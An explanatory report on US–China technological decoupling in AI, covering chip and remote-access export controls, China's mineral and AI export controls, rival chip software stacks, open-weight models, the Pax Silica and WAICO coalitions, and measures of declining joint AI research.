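# US–China technological decoupling and the division of AI into two ecosystems

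## What decoupling means and which controls drive it

Technological decoupling is the deliberate reduction of technological, commercial or scientific ties between two countries. The main tool of US–China decoupling in artificial intelligence (AI) is the export control, a rule that bans the supply of listed goods, software or technology to foreign users or requires a license for it. The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. China restricts the supply of minerals that chipmakers and other manufacturers need, and discourages its own companies from buying some American chips. In October 2026, it also proposed controls on AI technology. The feared result is two AI ecosystems, each with its own supply chains, standards, researchers and safety rules.

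Until a US rule took effect on 19 November 2026, for example, a Chinese company that could not buy the best American AI chips could often rent them. A data centre in, say, Malaysia bought the chips, and the Chinese company used them over the internet. US export rules did not bar this because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, had concluded in 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud fell outside its rules, and it reaffirmed this in 2014 (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). The Singapore data-centre company Megaspeed is suspected of selling such access (McQue, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, 2026).

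Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold, far fewer than the tens of thousands of chips in a frontier training run. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. Recommendation systems of the kind that online shops and social media companies run are exempt.

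### Decoupling, bifurcation, de-risking and the small yard

The November rule is an act of decoupling because a government deliberately cut a commercial tie. Bifurcation is an outcome in which two separate and partly incompatible systems exist. In smartphones, for example, Google stopped supplying its apps and services for new Huawei phones after Washington restricted sales to the Chinese company in 2019. Huawei built its own operating system, and the version it released in 2024 does not run Android apps, so a developer who wants both sets of customers has to write the app twice. Decoupling can stop well short of bifurcation. When Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within US limits, its Chinese customers got less computing power but kept using the same Nvidia software as everyone else.

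De-risking means cutting only the dependencies that a government judges dangerous. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, took the word from the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership* (Sullivan, 2023) describes his policy as "de-risking and diversifying, not decoupling". One of his examples was critical minerals, more than 80 percent of which China processes, and he proposed building capacity at home and with partners. He did not object to trade with China in general, which had set a record the year before.

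"Small yard, high fence" means guarding a few technologies strictly and leaving other trade open. The fence would enclose a leading AI chip but not the chip in a washing machine. Writers usually credit the phrase to Lorand Laskai and Samm Sacks, whose 2018 essay for Foreign Affairs also circulates as Majalla's *The Right Way to Protect America's Innovation Advantage*. In his speech of 12 October 2022 on the new National Security Strategy, published as *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), Sullivan said think tanks and universities had cited the concept for years, and added, "We are now implementing it." He placed "chokepoints for foundational technologies" inside the yard. A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain held by so few suppliers that they can deny it to others.

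A speech Sullivan gave earlier, at a summit on emerging technologies on 16 September 2022, matters at least as much for what followed. In it he abandoned the old "sliding scale", under which the United States tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors, and argued that in advanced logic and memory chips it must keep "as large of a lead as possible". This goal fits poorly with a small yard. Anything that helps the other side catch up in a general-purpose technology becomes a candidate for control, so the policy has no obvious limit of the kind that a list of weapons-related technologies would have.

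Some Americans thought the formula too weak from the start. Brookings collected reactions to Sullivan's 2023 speech, including one in which Oren Cass of the think tank American Compass argued that de-risking was insufficient and decoupling essential. Cass objected that Sullivan criticised faith in markets at home but relied on market forces in dealing with China.

### How a US rule reaches a factory in Taiwan

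A country can deny a rival only what the rival cannot easily get elsewhere. The AI hardware supply chain includes several such products, most of them made outside the United States. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading AI chips, but TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside the processor supply data fast enough to keep it from idling. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all of this memory. Chipmakers print the finest circuit patterns on silicon with extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells.

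American law applies to these foreign firms in several ways. The simplest rule covers goods of US origin, which stay under US controls after they leave the country, so a distributor in Singapore may need the US government's permission to resell an American server. Another covers foreign goods that contain more than a set share of controlled American parts. The most powerful, the foreign direct product rule, can place a product made entirely abroad under US jurisdiction if its maker used certain American technology or software, or equipment derived from them. TSMC's factories depend on American tools, and chip designers depend on American design software, so the rule can cover chips that have never entered the United States. The US government can also forbid American citizens and companies to help certain Chinese factories.

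A foreign firm that ignores these rules risks fines and a place on the Entity List, which names foreign parties that US suppliers may not serve without a licence. That threat is usually enough to make a chipmaker comply if it needs American tools and spare parts. Washington also used persuasion to restrict lithography exports. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an extreme-ultraviolet machine to China, and in 2023 the Netherlands and Japan added controls on other chipmaking equipment.

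### The US controls, 2022 to 2026

The first broad rule came in October 2022. Sullivan said that month that it covered the most advanced chips, the tools for making them, and supercomputing. It applied to all of China, whereas earlier restrictions had mostly named particular Chinese companies, which left other companies free to buy goods and pass them on.

The rule covered a chip only if it exceeded limits on both computing speed and the rate at which it exchanged data with other chips. So Nvidia lowered the data rate, kept most of the speed, and sold the resulting chips in China as the A800 and H800. In October 2023 BIS dropped the data-rate test. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, it also added more types of chipmaking equipment and extended the equipment controls beyond China and Macau to 21 other countries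 under a US arms embargo. From November 2023, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026), advanced chips for a company headquartered in China needed a licence even if the receiving office was in another country.

In December 2024 BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, a component that Chinese chip designers had still been able to buy from abroad. It also restricted more manufacturing tools and added 140 entities to the Entity List.

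The widest measure, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, came in January 2025, in the Biden administration's last days. Usually called the diffusion rule, it aimed to stop chips from reaching China through third countries. It sorted all countries into tiers and set licensing terms for each. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) explains that the rule also introduced controls on the weights of closed AI models, meaning the trained parameters that a developer keeps private. Industry and several allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

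That decision left doubt about which older requirements still applied. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported on whether Chinese companies had used the uncertainty to obtain Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia. BIS stated in guidance issued on 31 May 2026 that the licence requirement for Chinese-owned firms abroad had been in force all along.

US policy on selling AI chips to China changed repeatedly. In April 2025 the government blocked Nvidia from selling even the H20 there without a licence. In July it promised licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from those sales. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* describes a January 2026 rule that moved chips such as Nvidia's H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. This loosened policy further,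 since the H200 is more than six times as powerful as the H20 by the government's own measure of processing performance. Under the rule, applicants had to certify that American customers had enough supply, submit the chips to testing in the United States, and check who would use them, including remote users.

The November 2026 rule then closed the rental route. It also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on, though companies with US headquarters are exempt from this requirement if they file reports. The rule formally removes the diffusion rule, including its controls on model weights. Unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American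 Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

### China's controls

China's strongest chokepoint is in raw materials. It refines around nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and precision machinery, including the equipment in chip factories. It also dominates the supply of gallium and germanium, which some specialised chips require. Beijing began requiring export licences for those two metals in 2023. In December 2024, a day after the US memory controls, it banned their export to the United States. In April 2025, during the tariff dispute, it extended the licence requirement to seven rare earths.

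On 9 October 2025 China's commerce ministry announced export controls that closely resembled the American ones. A foreign manufacturer would need a Chinese licence to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value, or if it had used Chinese rare-earth processing technology. The ministry would individually review applications connected with advanced chips or with AI of potential military use. Ten days earlier Washington had adopted the affiliates rule, which widened its Entity List to cover firms at least half owned by companies on the list. The two governments agreed to suspend these measures after Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025) reports that China also agreed to issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite,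 and that the US suspension is scheduled to last until 9 November 2026.

Beijing has also contributed to decoupling by restricting demand for US chips. In July 2025, weeks after Washington promised licences for the H20, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip. Nvidia denied that its chips contained any back door. In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market, the RTX Pro 6000D. Beijing may have acted out of concern about security, a wish to guarantee customers for Chinese chipmakers, or both, and the public record does not show which.

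The newest Chinese proposal, which the commerce ministry published on 16 October 2026, is a draft of export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but leaves foreigners free to use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology that developers have already made public through open-source releases or papers, which matters a great deal because Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models. Open-source exports would also get simpler licensing. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. The proposal came in the same season that the United States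 removed model weights from its own control list.

### Has the yard stayed small?

The US government argues that it has extended its controls to new routes of access without changing their target. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) calls the November control "a logical extension of existing controls". The reasoning is that a Chinese company already needed a licence to receive the chips, so it should not get the same computing power by renting it. The exemption for recommendation systems, the computing threshold and the removal of the diffusion rule's worldwide licence requirement all support this reading. There is also a practical argument that a control with a known loophole imposes costs on honest exporters without stopping anyone else.

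Critics reply that each loophole closed widens the controls. When Washington restricts a chip, buyers turn to a slightly slower one, then to foreign subsidiaries, then to rented machines, and each new restriction brings more goods, firms and countries under American supervision. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, complained in March 2024 that Washington kept lengthening its sanctions lists. Morrison Foerster, a law firm whose clients have to comply with the rules, also describes controls that have expanded progressively since October 2022, "albeit in fits and starts". It says the November rule makes contestable assertions about the legal status of earlier data-centre deployments, which could expose operators to enforcement over business they had thought lawful.

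The government has a fair case that its controls cover a narrow range of products, but critics are right that their reach has grown. The controls cover more products than in 2022, but still fairly few: advanced chips, the memory used with them, and the tools and software to make them. Most trade between the two countries falls outside the controls, and the H200 decision even relaxed one of them. But many more people now have to ask permission or check their customers. Sullivan promised in 2023 that the measures would not target emerging economies, yet under a different administration, four of the five countries newly subject to licences are emerging economies. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) notes that governments which tolerate evasion may also face import restrictions.

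The 12 million threshold applies to a single data centre, or to several that are linked and operate as one. A Chinese company that rented from many unconnected sites, each just under the limit, would apparently remain outside the new control. To extend the control to such a company, Washington would have to add up each customer's use across every supplier in the world.

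## Which parts of AI are splitting

The AI stack is the set of layers an AI system depends on, from chips and chip software to data centres, models and applications. In September 2026 the economist Alicia García-Herrero argued in Caixin Global that governments can divide the hardware at the bottom of this stack but not the models above it. Officials can count and stop chips, but nobody can recall a model's weights after its developer has published them. People around the world already run Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. García-Herrero therefore expects two chip ecosystems, with software still crossing between them. She thinks this would be bad for everybody, because countries would pay for duplicate infrastructure and still not get the security that Washington and Beijing want.

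She is largely right about chips. Her claim about models is true of those already released, but a government can still block new releases. Large models also need the same chips that governments are counting.

### Chips and chip software

Much of Nvidia's hold on developers comes from CUDA, the software platform it released in 2007. Most AI developers write in a framework such as PyTorch, where multiplying two large tables of numbers takes one line. PyTorch runs that line by calling a kernel, a small program written for a particular type of chip, and on Nvidia hardware many of the kernels come from CUDA's libraries. Engineers inside and outside Nvidia have spent nearly two decades speeding them up and fixing bugs.

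CANN is Huawei's equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA for its Ascend chips. A developer with a standard model can install a Huawei extension to PyTorch and change little else. But companies that run models at scale write their own kernels to save time and memory, and they design these for the memory layout and arithmetic units of one chip. To move to Ascend, engineers have to rewrite the kernels, check that the results still match the originals closely enough, and tune them again for speed. They also have to replace Nvidia's software for passing data between chips. In a 2026 comparison of the two countries' AI industries, the consultancy BCG concluded that most production code would need rewriting. A large company can afford this, but a start-up may not.

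DeepSeek, the Chinese lab whose cheap R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025, has partly moved from Nvidia chips to Huawei's Ascend chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Ascend but had returned to Nvidia after persistent technical problems. In April 2026 it released V4, which BCG describes as optimised for inference on Ascend, though DeepSeek still trained it at least partly on Nvidia-designed chips. Inference, the running of a finished model, is easier to move than training, because training can tie thousands of chips together for weeks and one faulty link can interrupt the whole job.

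Huawei's chips are weaker than Nvidia's. The Ascend 910C, its main AI chip of 2025, scores about 12,000 on the US government's measure of total processing performance, against 15,800 for Nvidia's H100 and about 36,000 for the newer B200. Specifications Huawei published in September 2025 imply that its 950 series, planned for 2026, would score only about 8,000, and that the chip planned for late 2027 would roughly match the H100. Huawei makes up for this by joining more chips together. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that a Huawei system of 384 chips had about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's 72-chip system and used about four times the electricity. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei has had trouble making enough chips for this approach. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the US export-control office, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000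 AI chips that year. Bloomberg later reported that the company planned to make about 600,000 of the 910C in 2026.

### Slowing China or speeding up substitution

Supporters of the controls say they slow Chinese AI. Opponents say the controls push China to build its own chips sooner, so American companies lose a market and China isn't held back for long.

Some of the best evidence for a slowdown comes from Chinese developers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. The Business Times reported in November 2026, citing unnamed sources, that the Beijing lab Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas computing power. This is a forecast, and Moonshot might find other chips or more efficient methods, but unlike most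 evidence in this debate, it links a specific loss of computing power to a specific delay.

National totals are harder to interpret. BCG cites an estimate by the research group Exponential View that the United States has eight times as much AI computing power as China. But the leading American technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, compared with $63 billion for their Chinese counterparts, so a large gap would probably exist even without export controls. The controls may explain some of the difference in spending, since they prevent Chinese companies from buying some chips.

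Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called American export controls on chips a failure in May 2025 and said that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to about half in four years. Huang has an interest in selling chips to China, but there is little doubt that the share has fallen. According to BCG, state-funded data centres in China must now use only domestic chips. ByteDance, Nvidia's largest Chinese customer, has not been allowed to deploy high-end American chips even as Washington has permitted more exports. It is harder to say how much of this the controls caused, because Beijing set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the first broad American rule.

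The two claims are compatible because the United States restricts sales of both chips and the machines that make them. A ban on Nvidia chips gives Huawei customers, while a ban on lithography machines limits how many chips Huawei can supply. Chinese labs can therefore be short of computing power for some years while their orders help build a domestic industry. If a Chinese company masters advanced lithography, the shortage will ease and the new industry will remain. García-Herrero expects this would deepen the hardware split.

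Washington's decision to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China suggests that China's shift from American to domestic chips is hard to reverse. Beijing restricts the deployment of chips like the H200, so American policy alone no longer determines how far the two countries' hardware diverges.

The United States promotes its hardware in third countries. BCG describes an American effort to export bundles of chips, models, cloud services and software. The purpose is strategic as well as commercial, since every foreign company that builds on CUDA would have to pay to leave it. Export controls on these countries conflict with this aim, because a buyer who needs a licence for an American chip, and fears that the next administration may refuse it, has a reason to consider a slower Chinese one.

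### Models

Chinese developers supply many of the best open-weight models. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, observed in July 2026 that the strongest had come from Chinese labs since 2025. Moonshot announced its Kimi K3 that month and published the weights eleven days later. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that independent measures put K3 within one generation of the American frontier. Chinese models are also cheap. BCG puts the price of Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.6, the top Chinese model in May 2026, at $1.71 per million tokens (pieces of words), compared with $11.25 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

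By late 2025, total downloads of Chinese open models had passed those of American ones. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* counts more than 700 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models and over 180,000 models derived from them. Download counts overstate use because they include automated repeats and abandoned experiments. The derived models are better evidence of use because someone adapted each one.

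Saudi Arabia is using both American and Chinese AI technology. *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (Chan and Tang, 2026) reports that the Saudi AI company Humain launched a platform built on a Chinese open model in September 2026, and that the kingdom also has a deal with Nvidia for advanced chips. Even Japan, a close American ally in semiconductors, will not refuse cheap Chinese models for "lower-risk applications", according to Takahiro Tsuchiya, a professor at Kyoto University of Foreign Studies.

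Sharma thinks that free models may still create dependence. She compares them with Huawei's telecoms business and is concerned that China gives away the weights to sell the cloud services and hardware around them. BCG likewise expects each country's models to work best on its own chips over time, which would make switching between stacks more expensive even where the law allows it. The comparison with telecoms is limited, though, because a phone company with Huawei masts depends on Huawei for parts and maintenance, while anyone who has a model's weights can move them to another company's servers.

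García-Herrero and *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open-weight models, both correctly note that released weights cannot be recalled. But a downloaded model soon becomes outdated, and its users depend on the developer to publish a better one. In August 2026 Reuters reported, in an article carried by The Jerusalem Post, that Beijing was weighing restrictions on overseas access to some leading Chinese models. The export controls Beijing proposed in October would not affect old releases but might delay new ones.

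An open model's size also affects who can run it. In July Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, and promised to publish its weights. At one byte per parameter, a user would need 18 of Nvidia's H200 chips just to hold the model in memory. A country without such hardware could download the weights but would have to rent machines to run them, so chip controls would affect its use of even an open model.

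Closed models are easier to withhold because their developers keep the weights on their own servers. According to BCG, the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to suspend access to a newly released version of its Claude Mythos model for all foreigners, including those inside the United States. Anthropic had to suspend the model for every customer. The suspension was brief, but it gave foreign companies a reason to keep a backup model on their own machines.

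García-Herrero replies that capability spreads from closed models anyway through distillation, in which a lab sends many questions to another, usually stronger, model and trains its own to produce similar answers. The lab doesn't need the other model's weights. She considers this almost impossible to detect. That is probably true of small efforts, since a lab that asks for a few thousand programming solutions looks like any software company, but large campaigns leave traces. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it had linked more than 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese lab, MiniMax.

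Beijing rejects the American accusations of large-scale distillation and says the United States wants a monopoly in AI. It is unclear how much of Chinese labs' progress came from distillation. Stricter checks on accounts could widen the gap between the two countries' models if the share is large, but would have little effect if it is small, because the labs would continue to improve by their own methods.

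### Technical standards and political membership

A technical standard sets out how to build, test or document a product. Countries can use different standards without forming separate systems, as long as someone works out how the standards correspond. *Amid US-China tech rivalry, Singapore wants to be open to both* (Yew, 2026) reports that a Singaporean agency and a Chinese government institute have mapped their AI governance frameworks onto each other. Singapore had also mapped its testing framework onto the one published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. With such a mapping, a company that has met one set of requirements can see what it still has to do to meet the other.

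Pax Silica, the US-led political coalition on AI supply chains, began in December 2025 with seven signatories: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. It covers minerals, energy, chips, manufacturing and AI infrastructure. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) counts 25 signatories by August 2026, including the European Union, and 35 countries that had signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement on wider access to AI.

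Pax Silica has little formal power. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* calls it a non-binding declaration of intent that introduces no new semiconductor policies. Members do get access to shared investment opportunities and, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed*, "concierge" help with buying American AI products. Washington's real leverage comes from its export controls, which apply whether or not a country has signed the declaration.

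The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) has a more formal structure. It is an independent intergovernmental organisation that 29 countries founded in Shanghai in July 2026 on China's initiative, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The founders include Russia, Brazil, Pakistan, Indonesia and ten African countries. Brunei, Vietnam, Iran, Togo and Sudan signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). WAICO's stated aims include widening access to AI technology and promoting safe and ethical AI. It remains unclear how much authority it will have over its members.

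Washington at first tolerated members of its coalition also working with China. In January 2026 Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who designed Pax Silica, said he was not interested in a "purity test", according to Fortune's *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (2026). By August the State Department had taken a much stricter position in a draft letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. Reuters, which saw the draft, reported that it urged countries to "choose deliberately" and ruled out combining Pax Silica membership with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". A US official told Reuters that the message was "you can't have it both ways", though the draft did not name China.

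Reuters saw only an undated draft of the letter, which remained unsent on 9 November, according to *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (Alekeyev, 2026). Some accounts nevertheless treat it as delivered. In October, the State Department did tell the Associated Press that no country could be a trusted partner in Pax Silica while "substantively engaging" in initiatives with a competing vision. That wording leaves some room for a country that joins WAICO but does little there.

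### Kazakhstan and Singapore

Kazakhstan is the only country known to have joined both groups. It joined Pax Silica on 25 June 2026 and became a founding member of WAICO three weeks later. It joined both because it wants investment from each side and has critical minerals and cheap electricity, which AI companies need. Its government signed a deal involving Nvidia, worth up to $10 billion, for a cluster of data centres, while Chinese direct investment in the country reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025. Kazakhstan also developed its national language model with the Chinese company 01.AI and gave its teachers access to generative AI through OpenAI licences.

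Alekeyev argues in The Astana Times that Kazakhstan turns this dependence into influence by offering Washington a platform for its preferred norms and Beijing an institutional presence. This works only while both powers accept the arrangement. If Washington sent the letter as drafted, Kazakhstan would have to leave one group or risk Washington carrying out its threat.

Singapore was an original signatory of the Pax Silica declaration and has been invited to join WAICO. Its digital ministry, MDDI (2026), told parliament in September that it was still considering the invitation and that one-to-one comparisons between such initiatives were not very meaningful. García-Herrero says the Trump administration assured Singapore in May that joining Pax Silica did not oblige it to choose. She also thinks a ban on Chinese models would damage Singapore's economy and fail anyway, because companies could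 still download them. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said in November that some separation might be inevitable in sensitive, high-end technology, but he hoped for free choice in other areas. Two Chinese companies are already testing self-driving vehicles in Singapore, and the American company Waymo plans to start a service there in 2028.

The American chip licence requirement of November 2026 covers Singapore, a member of Pax Silica, as well as Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil, all founding members of WAICO. Alliance membership therefore would not have predicted which countries lost easy access to American hardware.

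Some researchers doubt that AI is splitting into just two blocs. Chatham House, a British institute, argues that military spending and fear of dependence may produce a multipolar AI industry, in which more countries build their own competitive systems. It acknowledges that this is speculative. The argument gains some support from France's Mistral, whose October 2026 model outperforms some advanced Chinese ones. But few countries have a company like Mistral, and those that do still need chips from elsewhere.

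### Chinese assessments of who loses

In January 2022 Peking University's Institute of International and Strategic Studies published a study of American and Chinese competition in information technology, AI and aerospace. It concluded that decoupling would hurt both countries, but China more. The institute soon withdrew the study. Emily Weinstein, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, discussed the removal at the time. Whatever the reason, the withdrawal made an assessment by prominent Chinese scholars harder to find, and what remains in print may not reflect the full range of Chinese opinion.

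Chinese state media were far more confident in 2026. *Washington's AI split strategy is already dead on arrival* (2026), a Global Times commentary on the draft letter, predicts that American pressure will speed up the growth of a parallel Chinese-led system and leave the US alliance as "a self-enclosed island". The specialists the newspaper interviewed for *US AI take-sides push risks tech split, seen as futile gamble* (Qi and Yin, 2026) were less cheerful about a split. Li Yong of the China Society for WTO Studies warned that two sets of standards and applications would impose costs on the whole world. Hu Qimu, who works for a forum on the digital economy, argued that American developers need Chinese industry as a place to apply their technology. A state newspaper selected these quotations, so they are weaker evidence of independent opinion than a scholar's own publication.

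The withdrawn study came out before the broad chip controls of October 2022 and the spread of Chinese open-weight models abroad. Its conclusion has proved more accurate for hardware than for models. Even the Global Times commentary concedes that a country that gave up ties with the United States would lose access to "the most advanced computing power".

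## Whether the research communities are separating

Researchers in the United States and China wrote more than 46,000 AI papers together over a decade, more than any other pair of countries, according to The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025). It is less clear whether this joint work is shrinking. Japanese government analysts found that joint US–China papers in all fields fell by 5 percent in 2021, but Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory found that joint AI papers rose by about 3 percent that year. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank that has warned since 2018 about university research with the Chinese military, found in *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* that joint work across 74 critical technologies peaked in 2019. WIRED found that 141 of the 5,290 papers (under 3 percent) accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS,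 a leading AI conference, had authors at both American and Chinese institutions.

All of these results could be correct, since they cover different fields and years and count different things.

### What the studies count

ASPI gives a joint paper more weight the more directly it connects the two countries. A paper by one American and one Chinese author counts for more than a paper that also has three German authors. ASPI then adjusts for the growth of research, because its data contain five times as many papers for 2024 as for 2005, and joint papers can become more numerous while making up a smaller part of the total. Its measure, collaboration intensity, divides joint papers by the geometric mean of the two countries' total research outputs:

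I = C / √(R_A × R_B)

C is the weighted number of joint papers, and R_A and R_B are the outputs of countries A and B. For example, if A publishes 100 papers and B publishes 400, and 10 are joint, the geometric mean of their outputs is 200 and the intensity is 10/200, or 0.05. If A later publishes 200 papers and B publishes 800, with 15 joint, the geometric mean is 400 and the intensity is 0.0375. Intensity has fallen by a quarter even though the number of joint papers has risen by half.

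Intensity can also fall when only one country's output grows, even if no researcher ends a partnership. If China's output quadruples and America's stays the same, joint papers have to double to keep the intensity constant.

ASPI found that the intensity of US–China research collaboration, a measure that adjusts for total output, was falling back towards its 2005 level. Its unadjusted count of joint work also fell after 2019, which growth in total output can't explain. The United States is still China's largest research partner, but its share of China's international collaborations has fallen from nearly half in 2016 to just over a quarter.

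The choice of database matters too. ASPI uses only Web of Science, while CSET, the Georgetown centre that runs ETO, merges six sources, including preprints and Chinese-language papers. ASPI found that China produced more of the highly cited papers in machine learning than the United States. When CSET repeated the comparison with its own data and methods, it found that the United States produced more.

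WIRED's percentage is low partly because WIRED divided by all NeurIPS papers, including those with no American or Chinese author. CSET found that joint papers made up 28 percent of highly cited American AI papers in 2021 and about 17 percent of highly cited Chinese ones. Even if only a third of the NeurIPS papers had an author at an American institution, WIRED's 141 joint papers would be 8 percent of that third. Joint work may have fallen sharply between 2021 and 2025, or WIRED and CSET may have identified authors' institutions differently. Nobody has yet applied one method to both years, so it is hard to say how much of the gap reflects a decline in joint work.

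### The network of AI research up to 2021

Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, compared the actual number of joint papers with the number that chance would produce. They took 1,992,760 AI papers published between 1990 and 2021 and built a network for each year, linking two countries if their researchers had written a paper together. They then generated 500 random versions of each year's network. In these versions every country keeps, on average, its number of partner countries and its total number of joint papers, but chance decides who works with whom. For each pair of countries they calculated a z-score:

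z = (observed joint papers − expected joint papers) / standard deviation

A z-score of 2 means that the actual number is two standard deviations above the average of the random networks. A negative score means that the two countries work together less than would be expected by chance. Gallo and colleagues did the same for citations, which they treat as a sign that knowledge is passing between countries.

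The method corrects for how much each country collaborates overall. In 2021 Italy wrote 198 AI papers with France, and Tunisia wrote 52. But those 52 were almost 15 percent of Tunisia's collaborations, compared with about 5 percent for Italy, so France matters far more to Tunisian research than one would guess from the raw counts.

Since 2008, American and Chinese researchers have written more AI papers together, and cited each other more, than researchers from any other pair of countries. Both counts kept rising, but more slowly than expected from the two countries' output, so the countries have been diverging in both collaboration and citation since the 2000s. In 2017–2021 the United States had unusually strong ties (an average z-score above 2) with 46 countries, while China had them with only 17, mostly neighbours and old partners such as Pakistan and Vietnam.

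Gallo and colleagues also sorted the 30 most productive countries by how their ties with each pole changed between 2000 and 2021. These are the main examples:

| Direction of change | Countries |
|---|---|
| Closer to the United States, further from China | United Kingdom, Germany |
| Closer to China, further from the United States | India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan |
| Closer to China, no clear trend with the United States | Australia, Brazil, Russia, Spain |
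| Closer to both | France, Italy, Netherlands, Canada, Japan, Israel |

The table shows changes in collaboration rather than its level. India, for example, moved away from the United States but still worked with it more than chance would predict. Some placements also depend on the random model, and in an alternative version Australia moved closer to both the United States and China. South Korea and Taiwan make much of the hardware in American AI systems, yet their AI research moved towards China.

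The AI papers in this dataset end in 2021, before the first broad chip controls of October 2022. The divergence therefore began before those controls, and the data cannot show whether they sped it up. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) cover the later years with 1.4 million papers from Web of Science. They call 2022–2025 a period of "strategic bifurcation", and Marina Zhang said in The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) that US–China partnership in AI peaked in 2019. "Bifurcation" seems too strong if it means two incompatible systems. Zhang describes two clusters of co-authors, one around each country, but researchers in both clusters still publish in many of the same places and can read each other's papers.

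### American policy and Chinese growth

The usual explanation for the decline starts with the China Initiative, a US Justice Department programme against economic espionage launched in November 2018. Few of its cases involved espionage charges, and in many of them prosecutors accused academics of not disclosing Chinese affiliations or income in federal grant applications. Also in 2018, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, began asking universities about their scientists' foreign ties. By July 2021 it had investigated at least 214 scientists, 90 percent of them in connection with China. The Justice Department ended the China Initiative in early 2022, but Congress is pushing to revive it.

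Other measures made contact harder. In 2020 the United States suspended entry for certain Chinese graduate students and researchers. The Biden administration later renegotiated the 1979 US–China science agreement and, according to ASPI, removed provisions encouraging ties between institutions outside government channels. The two governments signed the narrower version in December 2024, so it can't have caused a decline that began in 2019.

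Fear probably had a wider effect than the prosecutions. *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022), a survey of scientists of Chinese origin in the United States, found that most felt a chilling effect, and that engineering and computer science faculty were especially likely to consider avoiding federal grants. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, told The Wire China that colleagues worry even about giving a talk at a Chinese university.

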